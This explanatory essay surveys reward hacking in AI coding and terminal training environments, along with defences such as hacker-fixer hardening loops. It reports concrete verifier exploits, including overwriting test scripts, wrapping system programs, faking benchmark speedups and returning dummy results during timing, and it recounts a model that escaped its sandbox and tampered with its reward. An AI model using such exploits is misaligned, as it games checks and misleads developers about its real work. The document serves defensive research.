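OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the 731 tasks in the original SWE-bench Pro are broken. Agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers identified 249. Only one of the four main categories, tests that cover too little, lets incomplete work pass. The agent review put 4.1 percent of the benchmark in that category, and the engineers put 9.4 percent. Both reviews covered only tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, partly from records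 of failed attempts, so they probably missed some tasks that models wrongly pass. Rajan's figure of 23 percent for the repaired version also suggests that trying to exploit a test reveals more than reading it, although the tasks and definitions differ.

False rejections can still encourage exploitation, since GRPO reinforces an exploit most strongly when every honest attempt fails.

### A month-long freeze at Anthropic

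Public benchmarks are weak evidence about the environments AI labs use in training. The most direct account of training environments is Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to decide what to do about each one its monitoring flagged. Anthropic writes that reward hacks and misconfigurations "started outpacing our ability to filter or fix them."

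In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and, during the freeze, flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in its production mix. The reasons ranged from reward hacking to broken tasks and misconfiguration, and Anthropic's post doesn't give a figure for each. The hackable share could therefore be well below 10 percent, but it could also be higher, because some flaws escaped detection and human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some flags. Anthropic also rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, and every repaired environment had to pass the new review before returning to training.

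Anthropic thinks that environments that are hackable, or impossible to solve without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. To test the effect of hackable environments, it trained a model on 80 real ones that an earlier policy had exploited or that reviewers had found hackable. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward function. The experiment doesn't show how much harm the same 80 would do in a mix of mostly sound environments, which a developer would need to know to decide what share of hackable environments is acceptable.

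In a later post about Claude models that broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic states that reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder to reduce as models advance. Anthropic gives no measurements, and it makes the claim while arguing for a coordinated slowdown in AI development. Still, the company has seen several generations of models in training, and its claim fits the jump from 22 to 58 percent when Rajan switched to a stronger attacker.

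### From hackable tasks to rewarded exploits

How often a policy exploits its environments depends on its behavior as well as on the share of tasks that are hackable. Suppose 16 percent of tasks are hackable and half of a policy's honest attempts succeed. If the policy exploits the hackable tasks in 1 percent of its attempts at them, false passes make up about 0.3 percent of its rewarded rollouts. If training leads it to exploit those tasks every time, false passes make up 28 percent, even though the share of hackable tasks is the same.

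When a model is told to cheat, the number of exploits it produces depends on how readily it obeys as well as on how weak the tests are. Under this instruction, in the dataset Bercovich and colleagues published, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 1,495 exploits and 38 honest solutions, while Claude Opus 4.6 produced 1,119 exploits and 1,027 honest solutions. A model in training is not given this instruction.

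Researchers have to examine rewarded attempts to estimate how often exploits earn reward. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses the term "integrity gap" for the share of passes that a model did not earn. Rajan measured something similar in three public sets of training data, where the passing patches came from ordinary attempts. In the data behind a model called SWE-agent-LM-32B, 60 of 873 patches (6.9 percent) were wrong fixes that the tests had accepted. One made an exception for the exact path that the test checked. The figure was 5.4 percent in R2E-Gym's data and 2.3 percent in a set released by Nvidia. The first two samples left out patches identical to the reference, so the shares of all rewarded attempts would be slightly lower. Models made all the final judgments. A second model also reviewed the first set, and counting every patch that either model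 judged wrong would raise that set's figure to 10.5 percent.

Estimates of how many passes are wrong can disagree even more than counts of hackable tasks. On DeepSWE's public leaderboard, Rajan confirmed 12 wrong passes among 1,344, or 0.9 percent, requiring a visible difference in behaviour and agreement between three model reviews. Another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5 percent of the passing DeepSWE attempts it examined. The two audits used different models, attempts and confirmation rules, and a pass that breaks one minor requirement can count as wrong under one rule but not another. Many wrong passes are incomplete fixes with no sign of cheating.

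The share of environments that attackers exploit can understate the share that are exploitable. Zeng and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro attack 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. It exploited 37 percent of them within three attempts each when it couldn't see the verifier, and 95 percent when it could.

Some flaws escape strong attackers too. Rajan corrupted the correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks in known ways and ran them through the tasks' own verifiers. Five verifiers accepted wrong results. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full reward even when the locations of the minima were missing. One-shot attacks had exploited none of the five, and a more persistent attacker, with up to an hour per task, failed on the four it finished. Manual review also misses flaws. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) reports that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench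 2.0 revised 28 of its 89 tasks for version 2.1 after a community review. Rajan found that four of 142 leaderboard attempts on version 2 had wrongly passed, and the revision had fixed none of the flaws that let them through.

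## Whether the supply of exploits runs out

The builders of an environment can hope to close all its exploits if there are only a few, but if exploits are practically endless, the model being trained will just move on to another one after each repair.

An environment that limits the length of a rollout has a finite number of exploits, because it allows only finitely many sequences of actions, but there could still be thousands. Across many environments, thousands of exploits may belong to a few classes, such as replacing a program that the verifier calls, and one defence may then block hundreds of them. But a laboratory that keeps adding environments also keeps adding flaws, so the supply can continue even if builders could remove every exploit from each environment.

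### A theorem about imperfect rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, prove a result that looks at first like a proof that exploits never run out. They compare a true reward with a proxy, the reward that training actually uses. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward of a policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) the same under the proxy. The two rewards are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

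J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

This means the proxy gives π a higher value than π′, although π′ is better under the true reward. The theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities differ slightly from it. On such a set, the proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The theorem still applies if we consider only good policies, because the set of all policies within some margin of the best one also contains an open set.

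Their example of a cleaning robot illustrates why the condition matters. The true reward is 1 for each of three rooms cleaned, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot can only clean a room or leave it, this proxy is safe, because a plan that scores higher on the proxy gains at least one room and can lose at most the kitchen. The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can also clean a room some of the time. A robot that cleans only the attic scores 1 on both rewards. One that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90 percent of the time scores 1.9 on the true reward but 0.9 on the proxy, so the proxy ranks the better policy lower.

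A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If two rewards use genuinely different weights, some small change of policy raises one sum and lowers the other. An open set of policies always has room for that change, but a finite set may not. For finite sets, Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the policies' action frequencies, seen as points in space, must not all lie on one line. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward is unhackable on a set of just two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under the repaired reward.

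The main theorem is limited evidence about exploits because its definition of hackability also covers false rejections. A verifier might never pass bad work but reject one valid style of solution. A policy that solves every task in that style has a true score of 1 and a proxy score of 0. A policy that solves half the tasks, using an accepted style, scores 0.5 on both. The proxy ranks the two policies in the wrong order, so the rewards are hackable even though no exploit exists. The theorem's conclusion would therefore still hold if builders removed every false pass. The theorem also doesn't establish how many misranked policies there are or how hard they are to find, and Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

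Strictly speaking, the result may not apply to language models. A model can meet vastly more texts than it has parameters, so training can't adjust every action probability independently, and the policies it can reach probably contain no open set. For infinite sets of policies that contain no open set, Skalse and colleagues found some examples where the result holds and others where it fails.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

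Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, on an idea associated with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, deals more directly with repair. In its main example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. When the AI becomes capable enough to consider giving people heroin, they penalise that, and it turns to cocaine. They penalise the other known drugs, and it considers inventing a new one. After further patches, it plans to pay humans to administer the drug, and later to advertise it. Each penalty excludes what the programmers have seen, and the best remaining option is often something very similar that narrowly avoids the penalty.

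According to the article, this pattern should appear when three conditions hold. First, the AI must be searching for whatever meets some criterion, so that blocking one option leads it to similar ones. Second, the domain must contain too many similar options for anyone to list them all. Third, the designers must be unable to state exactly what they want. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, because a programmer can check every square. Chess meets the second but fails the third, because a program can recognise a win exactly, so nobody has to keep patching the definition of winning.

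Training environments differ on these conditions. The Sudoku environment in *RLVE* resembles chess, since a grid either obeys the rules or doesn't, and a model could earn undeserved reward only through tampering or a leaked answer. The virtual-display task from SETA meets all three conditions, since the policy can search a whole operating system and the verifier relies on indirect signs of a working display. By this argument, exploits should run out in some environments but keep appearing in others, including many terminal tasks.

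The argument also relies on the AI's growing ability. In the story, most of the new strategies appear after the AI becomes more intelligent, so it gives little evidence about how long an attacker of fixed ability would keep finding new ones. A commenter called Paul doubts that anyone would build a system that maximises some quantity minus a list of ad hoc penalties, because this looks "totally doomed". Builders who patch a verifier one exploit at a time are doing something rather close to that. But patches vary in breadth, and Arbital assumes narrow ones. A check for one fake program is narrow, like the penalty for heroin, whereas moving a timer out of the policy's reach blocks every exploit that alters the timer.

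### What happened in ordinary software

Security researchers have used data to debate whether the supply of holes in software runs out. Finding and patching holes is worthwhile mainly if it leaves fewer for attackers to discover. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out that the rate of discovery in a piece of software stays constant over long periods. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology blog, summarised his analysis as showing little if any depletion. The blog's own rule of thumb was one serious security bug per 3,000 lines of released code, or thousands in a large product.

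Ben Laurie replied that such a result might imply infinitely many bugs, which he found hard to believe (quoted in Bellovin 2004, *Re: Is finding security holes a good idea?*). But a large finite number of bugs would produce much the same result. Suppose a product has 10,000 bugs and its developers find and fix 50 in the first year. If discoveries then fall in proportion to the bugs remaining, the developers will still find about 48 a year a decade later, a decline too small to distinguish from noise.

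New code can hide depletion too. Whelan (2004), in *RE: Paper announcement*, compared Rescorla's argument to bailing out a ship that takes in water at a constant rate. The water level doesn't go down, so the sailor concludes that bailing has no measurable effect and stops. Ozment and Schechter dealt with this problem in *Milk or Wine* (2006), a study of the operating system OpenBSD, by separating flaws in old code from flaws in later additions. Reports of flaws in the old code did decline, but slowly, and the median lifetime of those flaws was at least 2.6 years. So repair can deplete the flaws in code that is otherwise unchanged.

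The security specialist Dan Geer asked in a 2014 talk whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Fixing one takes something valuable from attackers if vulnerabilities are sparse, but makes almost no difference if they are dense. A training environment may have both kinds of component, with a test script short enough to contain only a few flaws and a container around it that exposes a whole operating system, where there may be many.

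Exploits also recur across training environments, which makes the supply easier to exhaust. Zhong and colleagues saw the same patterns in different terminal benchmarks, including reading answers from unguarded files and replacing system programs with wrappers. They also collected 15 publicly reported ways to cheat on KernelBench, the collection of graphics-processor tasks. Eleven target the system that times and checks submissions, and only four depend on the mathematics or structure of a particular problem. When the team hardened 100 of these tasks together, one task's final verifier contained patches from 13 other tasks and none from its own.

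The same exploits recur most where tasks share a verifier. A gap in one task's tests, like the one that let a WebAssembly interpreter score well by printing "error", has to be fixed separately.

### Estimating what remains

Ecologists have a similar problem when they catch animals and want to know how many species they have missed. Marcel Böhme, a researcher in software testing, proposed in *STADS* (2018) that testers could use the ecologists' methods. For exploits, each successful attack is a captured animal and each mechanism is a species. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next success will use a new mechanism is

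f₁ / n,

where n is the number of successes so far and f₁ is the number of mechanisms seen exactly once. If 200 successful attacks include 12 exploits seen once, the estimate is 12/200, or 6 percent. To see why, take each of the 200 successes in turn and pretend that it came last. It would have revealed a new exploit only if no other success used the same one, which is true of exactly 12.

The estimate applies only to the next successful attack. If 20 percent of attempts succeed, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new exploit is about 1.2 percent. The estimate also doesn't show how many exploits are left, since the 6 percent could come from one fairly common exploit or from hundreds of rare ones. A related formula from the statistician Anne Chao gives a rough lower bound on the number unseen, f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. If six exploits appeared twice, the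 bound is 144/12, or 12 unseen exploits.

Both formulas assume that future attacks resemble past ones. A patch breaks this assumption because attackers that would have used the closed route now try others, so the count has to start again. The assumption also fails when the attacker changes. In one KernelBench task, the verifier calculated speedup by dividing the reference program's running time by the submission's. An attacker that had read this code found the reference program in memory and made it do pointless multiplications, which produced a reported speedup of 93,862 times. Zhong and colleagues recorded this kind of exploit twice among attackers that could read the verifier and never in 49 attempts by attackers that couldn't, so an estimate based on those 49 attempts would not have revealed it.

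Researchers can measure what an auditor misses by planting flaws. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, add deliberate flaws to text games, such as a hidden file with the solution or a bug in readable source code. Software records each time a model uses one, so no judge has to interpret the model's behaviour. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* does the same in 89 terminal tasks by adding a folder that contains the reference solution and the tests. It describes its measurements as "sound but not complete" because they never flag a model that leaves the folder alone, but they miss every exploit that doesn't involve the folder.

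Both works measure how often models exploit flaws, but the same method could test auditors. Suppose builders plant 20 flaws in a set of environments, and an audit finds 15 of them along with 30 real ones. If the audit also found 75 percent of the real flaws, there were 40 real flaws in total and it missed 10. This estimate is rough because so few flaws were planted. A 95 percent confidence interval for the audit's success rate runs from 51 to 91 percent, so the number of real flaws missed could be from 3 to 29. The builders must remove the planted flaws before training.

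A bigger problem is that real flaws may be different from planted ones or harder to find. In Roth and colleagues' games, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast used the hidden solution in 56 percent of trajectories and the planted bug in 32 percent, while Qwen3.6-Plus used them in 12 and 50 percent. The models were not auditing, so these figures reflect willingness as well as skill. They still suggest that an auditor tested only on leaked solutions could do much better or worse on other flaws. Planted flaws need to cover every kind that occurs in real environments to be informative, and nobody knows what all those kinds are.

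### One verifier over 14 rounds

The KernelBench experiment is a more direct test because it followed one verifier through repeated repairs. In a typical round, one model attacked the verifier and another patched it, though in some rounds the second model only imported patches from other tasks. The attacker, Gemini 3 Flash, could read the verifier's code during most of the attack rounds.

Zhong and colleagues then tested saved versions of the verifier for one task, matrix multiplication, on a fixed set of attacks by the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had not seen the code. In 133 of these attacks, the model had a hint that described a publicly reported exploit, and in 49 it had none. The patches had made the verifier too strict, so the team also tested versions in which a model had relaxed the checks that rejected valid work:

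| Round | Hinted attacks that succeed, relaxed | Unhinted attacks that succeed, relaxed | Unhinted attacks that succeed, original patches | Valid solutions accepted, original patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before hardening | 62% | 76% | – | 98% |
| 2 | 17% | 2% | not reported | not reported |
| 5 | 41% | 61% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 94% |
| 13 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

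(The relaxed versions accepted 98 percent of valid solutions throughout, and the row before hardening shows the verifier without any patches.)

At round 5, the success rate of unhinted attacks rebounded from 2 to 61 percent. The team scored the same submissions each time, so the attacker cannot have improved. The original patches from that round stopped all the unhinted attacks, but they also rejected every valid solution. Apparently the verifier was relying on checks that blocked cheating and valid solutions alike, and relaxing them let both through. A second set of attacks, by Claude Opus 4.7, showed almost no rebound, with an unhinted success rate of 2 percent at both rounds. Perhaps round 5 reopened a route that Gemini used often.

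Repairs could also undo one another. At round 11, the patching model narrowed a check that was rejecting an ordinary solution, so 94 percent of valid solutions passed. By round 13, patches imported from other tasks had overwritten this fix.

From round 8 onwards, every attack in the fixed set failed. Repairs had closed the publicly known exploits and those that Gemini 3.1 Pro found without seeing the code. But the attacker in the loop, a weaker model that could read the code, was still finding new exploits after 14 rounds, when the experiment stopped at about its 24-hour limit. Zero successes in 49 attempts is also consistent with a true success rate of up to about 6 percent. An attack counted as successful only if the reported speedup was at least twelvefold, so a false fivefold speedup would not have counted, though it could still earn reward in training.

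In versions of the experiment without patches from other tasks, how soon the attacker ran out of exploits depended on whether it could read the code. An attacker that couldn't see the code ran out at round 2, but the verifier was still weak. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 20 percent of unhinted attacks on it, and Opus 4.7 succeeded in 61 percent, exactly its rate before hardening. An attacker that could read the code ran out at round 8, and by then all the unhinted attacks failed. Perhaps it didn't run out in the main run because patches imported from other tasks kept changing the code and opening new routes.

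All of this concerns one task, which shares its verifier with 99 others. On terminal tasks, where verifiers vary more, hardening made attacks rarer but did not stop them.

### A hundred rounds of patched rules

Unlike the attacker in the KernelBench loop, a policy in training learns from its successes. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, studied a learning attacker in SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated systems of rules. For 32 of them, the team took real regulations and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. The policy, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, reads the rules and proposes a plan, and a second model simulates the outcome and scores it. When a plan exploits a loophole, a new rule forbidding it goes into the prompt, and the policy tries again. Any plan that breaks an added rule gets no reward.

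After ten iterations of this training, the policy had rediscovered loopholes that correspond to 61 percent of the real amendments. A copy of the model that saw a growing list of patches but received no training reached 43 percent. So an attacker that doesn't learn may appear to run out of exploits well before a policy in training would.

The team extended five of the runs to 100 iterations:

| Rules | Distinct loopholes found | Patches added | Iteration with the highest score |
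|---|---|---|---|
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 |
| Government procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 |
| NBA salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 |

Liu and colleagues report that loopholes kept accumulating, and they conclude that the cycle of discovery and patching never stabilizes. Their figures also allow a more hopeful reading. Three of the five runs reached their best score by iteration 12, so later loopholes generally scored lower. In four of the five, no plan passed at the final iteration. By then the patches may have closed every loophole the policy could find, or they may have become so restrictive that legitimate plans failed too.

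The loophole counts probably overstate the supply of exploits. Many patches blocked a particular wording but not the underlying mechanism, and the policy changed its wording to fit. In the drug-patent and credit-card runs, later plans often used the same mechanism as earlier ones. If each mechanism counts as one exploit, the 64 loopholes may amount to far fewer than 64 exploits. But a narrow patch to a verifier can fail in the same way, letting the policy keep earning reward from the same mechanism in a new form.

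SocioHack's reward may also have kept the model searching for loopholes. It ranks plans within each group, so a weak loophole can still earn a good reward if the other plans are weaker. SocioHack's rules and patches are sentences that a model interprets, whereas a verifier is usually code that either blocks an action or doesn't. SocioHack's numbers therefore shouldn't be applied to coding environments.

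SocioHack also includes 40 artificial systems, so real loopholes can be compared with planted ones. Liu and colleagues write that discovery levels off much earlier in the artificial systems, but the difference is modest. The first five strategies accounted for 93 percent of the real amendments that the policy would eventually match, compared with 97 percent in the artificial systems.

### When new environments keep arriving

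Even if builders can exhaust the exploits in each environment, new environments bring new flaws. Suppose that builders introduce 100 flaws a month and repair 25 percent of the existing stock each month. If Sₜ is the stock at the start of month t, then

Sₜ₊₁ = 0.75 Sₜ + 100.

The stock of flaws stops changing when repairs equal arrivals, at 0.25 S = 100, or S = 400. Whatever the starting point, the gap between the stock and 400 shrinks by a quarter each month. A backlog of 1,000 flaws falls to about 507 after six months and 419 after a year.

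When the stock is at 400 flaws, builders repair 100 a month, but the stock doesn't shrink because they also introduce 100. If they stopped repairing, it would reach 1,600 a year later. To lower the stock permanently, they would have to introduce fewer flaws or repair a larger share each month. Either halving the number introduced or doubling the share repaired would bring it down to 200.

If a new model can use 500 old flaws that its predecessor could not, the number of usable flaws rises from 400 to 900. Six months later the number is still about 489, and by then another model may have arrived.

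In the model, the stock of flaws levels off only because repairs increase with the stock. If a team can repair at most 80 flaws a month and 100 arrive, the stock keeps growing by 20 a month. Anthropic's account of early 2026, when it was producing environments faster than it could vet them, seems closer to this case.

The stock of flawed environments can grow without their share of all environments growing. Suppose that a laboratory adds 10 percent more environments each month than the month before, that one in ten new environments has a flaw, and that builders still repair a quarter of the flaws each month. The flawed stock and the total number of environments both end up growing by 10 percent a month, and the flawed share settles at about 2.9 percent. By this measure hardening would be keeping pace, even though the supply of exploits never runs out.

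The calculation assumes that builders can find every flaw eventually. Suppose that, in the original example, 5 of each month's 100 new flaws escape every audit. The stock of detectable flaws still levels off, at 380, but the others accumulate, reaching 120 after two years, almost a quarter of the total. More repair work wouldn't reduce that number unless the auditors also got better at finding flaws.

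## Using models to find and repair flaws before training

When new flaws appear faster than people can repair them, builders can give some of the work to models. The best-studied method is the *hacker-fixer loop*, in which one model attacks a verifier, a second patches it, and valid solutions are rerun to test the patch. Zhong and colleagues published the first version in June 2026, and Zeng and colleagues, an overlapping team, published a stricter version in October. Both teams ran the loop on finished environments while no model was being trained.

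### One round of the loop

Before the first round, Zeng and colleagues run each task's reference solution in a throwaway container and list the files it changes. From then on, the tests run in a separate sandbox that receives only the listed files, a setup the team calls *verifier separation*. A solver model that can see the reference solution then attempts each task, and the team drops any task the solver fails. They also collect valid solutions from earlier attempts by weaker models.

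One of the Terminal-Bench tasks asks for a command-line image classifier, but a program could pass by using the image's file name to look up the answer. The attacking model receives the task instruction, an order to earn the reward without doing the work, and a read-only copy of the verifier. It has three attempts per round and can read summaries of the failed ones.

A judge model then decides whether a rewarded attempt was an exploit. If it was, the fixer receives the attack, the reference solution and some of the other valid solutions. The fixer may change the workspace, the verifier or the list of outputs, but not the instruction. It is prompted to check what a program does rather than search the source for suspicious text. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long coding tasks, the developers applied the same principle and attacked their own verifiers while building them. Their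 check for a Lua interpreter includes programs that must stop with an error, so an interpreter that runs every program to the end fails.

In the classifier task, the fixer added checks on the image content and cut the list of outputs from the whole application folder to the files it expected. The patch then had to pass three checks:

1. A reviewing model looks for changes that weaken the tests, hide them or alter what counts as finishing the task.
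2. Every stored valid solution runs again and must pass.
3. A fresh solver attempts the task from the original instruction alone and must pass too.

All 11 stored solutions passed, but the fresh solver wrote a launcher that needed a second file. The shortened list left that file out, so a valid solution failed. The loop rejected the patch and returned the error to the fixer, which added the file and kept the image checks. The revised patch passed everything.

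Once the loop accepts a patch, the next round attacks the patched verifier. Where possible, the loop adds the fresh solver's solution to the stored ones, so later patches have to accept it as well. The loop runs for up to 15 rounds and usually stops early only if all three attacks in a round fail. Zhong's version has no reviewer and relies mainly on one attempt by the solver.

### Why the attacker can read the verifier

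A policy in training normally sees the instruction and the workspace but not the verifier's code. Zhong and colleagues call an attacker with this view *blind*, and one that can also read the code *verifier-aware*. The team mainly wants to stop blind attacks, but the loop's attacker is verifier-aware because it is a weaker model than those the environment must withstand, and reading the code helps it find flaws it would otherwise miss. A patch that removes a flaw also stops attackers that found it some other way.

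Both teams tested this by hiding the code from the loop's attacker. In Zeng's experiment on Terminal-Bench, this raised the success rate of later blind attacks by Claude Opus 5 from 12 to 26 percent. In Zhong's, hardening against a blind attacker made some attacks easier. The team gave a strong model eight publicly documented exploits, most of which replace a program that the test script calls, such as the shell. Not counting honest solutions, these exploits succeeded in 43 percent of attempts on the original verifiers, 51 percent on verifiers hardened against a blind attacker, and 35 percent on verifiers hardened against an attacker that could read the code. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the blind attacker never tried replacing programs, and that the patches against its other attacks added shell commands that the documented exploits could hijack.

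An attacker with the code can also waste rounds on tricks that no blind policy would discover, such as overwriting an internal variable by name. Zhong's team therefore prompts the attacker to ignore exploits it would have had almost no chance of finding without the code. The team also withdraws code access for the last two of ten attack rounds, so the loop ends with a test against blind attacks.

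### Sharing patches between tasks

Many tasks use the same testing code, so separate loops would keep rediscovering the same flaw. Zhong and colleagues give their fixers a shared repository and ask them to contribute only patches that would help other tasks. When new patches appear there, a task's loop imports them instead of running its next attack. It can't do this twice in a row, because a loop that only imported patches would never search for flaws in its own task.

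The repository collected 171 contributions from 45 KernelBench tasks. They include random seeds that a submission can't predict, from one task, and code that runs the reference program and the submission in separate processes, from others. In the versions with a blind attacker, sharing these contributions cut the success rate of documented exploits on the matrix-multiplication task from 52 to 6 percent. Sharing helped less on Terminal-Bench, where tasks have less code in common. There, adding the repository to a loop with a verifier-aware attacker lowered the success rate of blind attacks from 24 to 17 percent, but the share of ordinary attempts that passed also fell, from 73 to 65 percent.

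A shared repository can also spread mistakes. Late in the KernelBench run, imported patches overwrote a working correction. For their own KernelBench experiment, Zeng and colleagues had fixers share written notes. Each note describes the attack, the repair, the assumptions behind the repair and any valid behaviour it forbids, and the software adds whether the loop accepted the patch. A borrowed repair must still pass all the usual checks, and fixers can learn from notes on rejected patches what not to try. This looks like a better design, but the team did not test the loop without the notes, so it is unknown how much they helped.

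### Results against stronger models

Zhong and colleagues hardened 77 Terminal-Bench tasks using Google's Gemini 3 Flash as attacker, fixer and solver in a loop, then tested the hardening with attacks by the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without hints, Pro's attacks passed the verifier in 39 percent of attempts before hardening and 17 percent afterwards. When it was given the documented exploits as hints, its success rate fell only from 50 to 39 percent. The most effective exploit leaves a background process running that waits for the test script to appear and then overwrites it. This still worked in 73 percent of attempts after hardening, down from 87 percent, because the tests ran in the same container as the attacker. On KernelBench, where all tasks share one verifier, the same loop reduced the success rate of attacks without hints to zero.

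Zeng and colleagues used two of OpenAI's smaller models for hardening, GPT-5.6-Luna on terminal tasks and GPT-5.6-Terra on KernelBench. The attackers were the stronger GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded before and after hardening:

| Tasks and model | Blind attacks | Blind attacks with hints | Verifier-aware attacks | Ordinary attempts that pass |
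|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-Sol | 43.5 → 7.8 | 88.2 → 2.3 | 82.4 → 49.3 | 90.5 → 92.5 |
| Terminal-Bench, Opus 5 | 69.9 → 12.1 | 95.4 → 5.2 | 99.3 → 63.1 | 93.1 → 91.2 |
| Terminal-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2 → 8.2 | 23.2 → 1.0 | 83.3 → 40.2 | 80.7 → 79.1 |
| SETA, Opus 5 | 90.1 → 35.1 | 98.7 → 15.9 | 98.9 → 74.2 | 95.3 → 90.3 |
| KernelBench, Opus 5 | 93.1 → 0.0 | 67.9 → 0.0 | 98.1 → 81.1 | 98.7 → 98.1 |

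Hardening stopped most blind attacks on Terminal-Bench and all blind attacks by Opus 5 on KernelBench, with little loss of valid solutions. Separation alone accounts for much of this. In most cases, attackers that could read the verifier still succeeded about half the time or more. When Opus 5 could read the verifier and had three attempts at each task, it exploited 72 percent of the hardened Terminal-Bench tasks and 89 percent of the hardened KernelBench tasks.

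SETA is probably the best guide to training environments, because its tasks are generated automatically in large numbers. Hardening worked least well there against blind attacks, and about a third of Opus 5's attempts still succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate on ordinary attempts at SETA tasks fell from 92.5 to 84.5 percent.

An attack counts toward these rates only if GPT-5.6-Sol confirms that it was an exploit, so Sol judged its own attacks as well as those of the other two models. Environments with planted flaws, like those in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, could be used to check its verdicts.

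### Can weak models prepare environments for strong ones?

Both teams conclude that a weaker model can harden a verifier against stronger ones, which would let developers use current models to prepare environments for future ones. The results support this for blind attackers. Patches from a loop that used only OpenAI models also stopped most attacks by Anthropic and Google models.

The verifier-aware results show that many flaws remain and that strong models can exploit them when given the verifier's code. Without the code, a policy may still find some of them, because it gets far more than three attempts at a shared flaw and learns from each reward. A more capable policy may also be better at guessing how the tests work. Zhong and colleagues treat access to the code as a way to anticipate stronger attackers. On that reasoning, Opus 5's 63 percent suggests what a later model might achieve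 without the code, though the figure may be too high because some exploits depend on details that nobody could guess.

When the loop stops early, that isn't strong evidence that the verifier is secure either. In one KernelBench task, a program has to compute averages over a large array. The attacker first overwrote the stored correct answers with zeros. After several repairs, it returned correct results during the accuracy test and zeros during timing to save computation. When the fixer began checking the timed results as well, the attacker computed the answer once and reused it, so the fixer supplied fresh inputs for every run. The next three attacks failed and the loop stopped. Opus 5 later got past this verifier by moving the computation from the graphics processor to the CPU, where the timer didn't measure it.

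The same problem affects tests with only a few attempts. Before hardening, Opus 5's blind attacks succeeded at least once on 295 tasks across the three collections. After hardening, it failed in all three attempts on 201 of those tasks. But if an attack works one time in five, three attempts will all fail about half the time.

The loop also works only on tasks that its solver can complete, because it can't accept even a good patch if every fresh solve fails. Zeng and colleagues tested 102 Terminal-Bench tasks that Luna could both solve and exploit, and the three stronger models passed between 81 and 93 percent of ordinary attempts even before hardening. Training reinforces exploits most strongly on tasks that the policy can't yet solve, and a weak solver probably can't solve those either. Builders could use a stronger solver or stored solutions for such tasks, but neither team tested how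 well the loop works on them.

Zhong and colleagues are more cautious about the gap between model generations. They expect the loop to work best when the attacker and policy come from the same generation, because similar models tend to think of similar exploits. They recommend updating the attacker periodically for later generations. Neither study measured how large the gap can become before the patches stop working or trained a policy in the hardened environments.

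### What each part contributes

Zeng and colleagues removed parts of their loop and had Opus 5 attack the resulting verifiers. They also compared it with a cheaper method, which collects up to 15 successful attacks on the separated environment and then makes a single repair. These are the results on Terminal-Bench, in percent of attempts:

| Method | Blind attacks | Verifier-aware attacks | Ordinary attempts that pass |
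|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 69.9 | 99.3 | 93.1 |
| Full loop | 12.1 | 63.1 | 91.2 |
| Loop's attacker can't read the verifier | 25.8 | 91.2 | 93.8 |
| No checks on patches | 7.5 | 57.5 | 71.2 |
| One repair, with checks | 24.5 | 83.3 | 93.8 |
| One repair, without checks | 18.6 | 72.5 | 83.0 |

When patches weren't checked, attacks succeeded less often than with the full loop, but ordinary attempts failed much more often. Most of the increase in failures had happened by the second round. A low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is good unless we also know what share of valid solutions it accepts.

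The three checks overlap considerably. Without the replay of stored solutions, 87.6 percent of ordinary attempts passed, but dropping only the review or only the fresh solve did not lower the pass rate. The fresh solve did catch the error in the image-classifier task, but such errors may be rare, or the other checks may catch most of them. The team reports one result for each version, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

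The single repair left more flaws than the loop because some flaws only become useful after others are closed. In the Astropy task, for example, which asks for a fix to nested models, both methods added regression tests that the attacker couldn't edit, but those tests relied on a comparison function from NumPy, a mathematics library. In the loop, the next attack replaced that function with one that did nothing. The fixer then wrote its own comparison function, the attacker found a way to overwrite it, and the fixer moved the comparison into the tests. The single repair never faced these attacks, and its tests still relied on NumPy. Opus 5, with access to the code, passed the single repair's tests in all three attempts but failed all three against the loop's final version.

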